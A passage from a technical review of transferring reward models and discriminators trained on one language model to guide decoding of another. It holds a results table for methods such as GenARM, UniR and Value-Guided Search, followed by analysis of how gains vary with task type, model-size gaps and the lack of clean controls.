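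| Portable Reward Tuning | Small Llama, Qwen, Falcon | Larger or newer models | Maths, instructions | Yes | Emulated fine-tuning | Comparable |
| Portable Reward Tuning | Falcon 3 1B | Falcon 3 7B, 10B | Code | Yes | Unguided | Worse |
| GenARM | None | Tulu 2 70B | Preferences | Yes | DPO | Over 70% of DPO's gain |
| Weak-to-strong search | None | Llama 3 70B | Preferences | No | Unguided | 34.4 to 37.9 |
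| ByteSampler | OLMo2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | Maths | No | Unguided | 55.3 to 76.6 |
| RAST | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | Maths | Yes | Unguided | 33.7 to 36.3 |
| UniR | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 14B | Maths | Yes | Unguided | 51.1 to 53.6 |
| UniR | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Maths | Yes | Unguided | 33.7 to 35.5 |
| UniR | Llama | Qwen | Maths | No | Unguided | 35.6 to 18.3 |
| Value-Guided Search | DeepSeek 1.5B | DeepSeek 7B | Maths | Yes | Majority vote | 50.5 to 56.4 |
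| Value-Guided Search | DeepSeek 1.5B | DeepSeek 14B | Maths | Yes | Majority vote | 59.6 to 61.0 |
| Process reward models | Other models | DeepSeek 1.5B | Maths | Not needed | Majority vote | 39.7 to 40.2 and 41.6 |

Guides for toxicity, preferences and instruction following transferred to other models without a clear failure. For these properties, the right choice at a given point, such as leaving out an insult or answering in the requested format, is often the same for every model. The failures and the smallest gains are in maths and code, where the best continuation depends on what the model can complete correctly. This agrees with the theory, but the largest gain in the table, ByteSampler's 21 points, is also in maths. That gain was on a model that had not been tuned to follow instructions, so it may reflect better instruction following.

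Gains also tend to shrink as the target model gets larger than the source. Value-Guided Search helped much less at 14B than at 7B, and GenARM beat DPO at 7B but fell behind it at 70B. Weak-to-strong search is an exception, since its pair of 7B models helped Llama 3 70B about as much as it helped smaller models. In most of the experiments, something else changed along with size, such as the number of samples or the room for improvement, so those experiments don't isolate the effect of the size gap.

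No experiment in the table has a clean control, which would be a discriminator retrained for the target by the same method. The comparisons with DPO fine-tune the target itself, which shows how good the target could become but not how good a discriminator trained for it would be. The closest substitutes compare RAST with UniR, and the process reward models with Wang and colleagues' discriminator. In both, the guide trained for the target did better by 4 to 6 points, but the training methods also differed. Chijiwa and colleagues trained rewards on two sizes of source model in each of three families, but each reward model is as large as its source. Within a family, switching to a source that better matches the target therefore also changes the size of the reward model. The earlier comparison of prefix filters across models is less affected by this problem, but it measured how well the filters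 recognise existing failures, not how well they guide another model.

Rules decided the score in 11 of the 18 rows. Nine of those 11 concern maths, where the rule mostly compares a final answer with the correct one, and the other two concern length and code. None of the 11 is a dedicated test of keywords, grammars or verse, the properties on which researchers tested NADO, SHIM and FUDGE, although some of IFEval's instructions require particular keywords or formats. Only Value-Guided Search took a success probability learned from a source model's own completions and applied it to a new base model, and it used the estimates to choose between blocks of 4,096 tokens. No test in the table used such a discriminator, trained for one model with a yes-or-no checker, to change the odds of each token another model generated.

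The experiments also measured accuracy, preference or distance from the unguided model, but not distance from the target model's correct conditional distribution. They would therefore not have detected an error like the one in the binary-digit example, where guidance with the moved discriminator produced only valid strings but in the wrong proportions.
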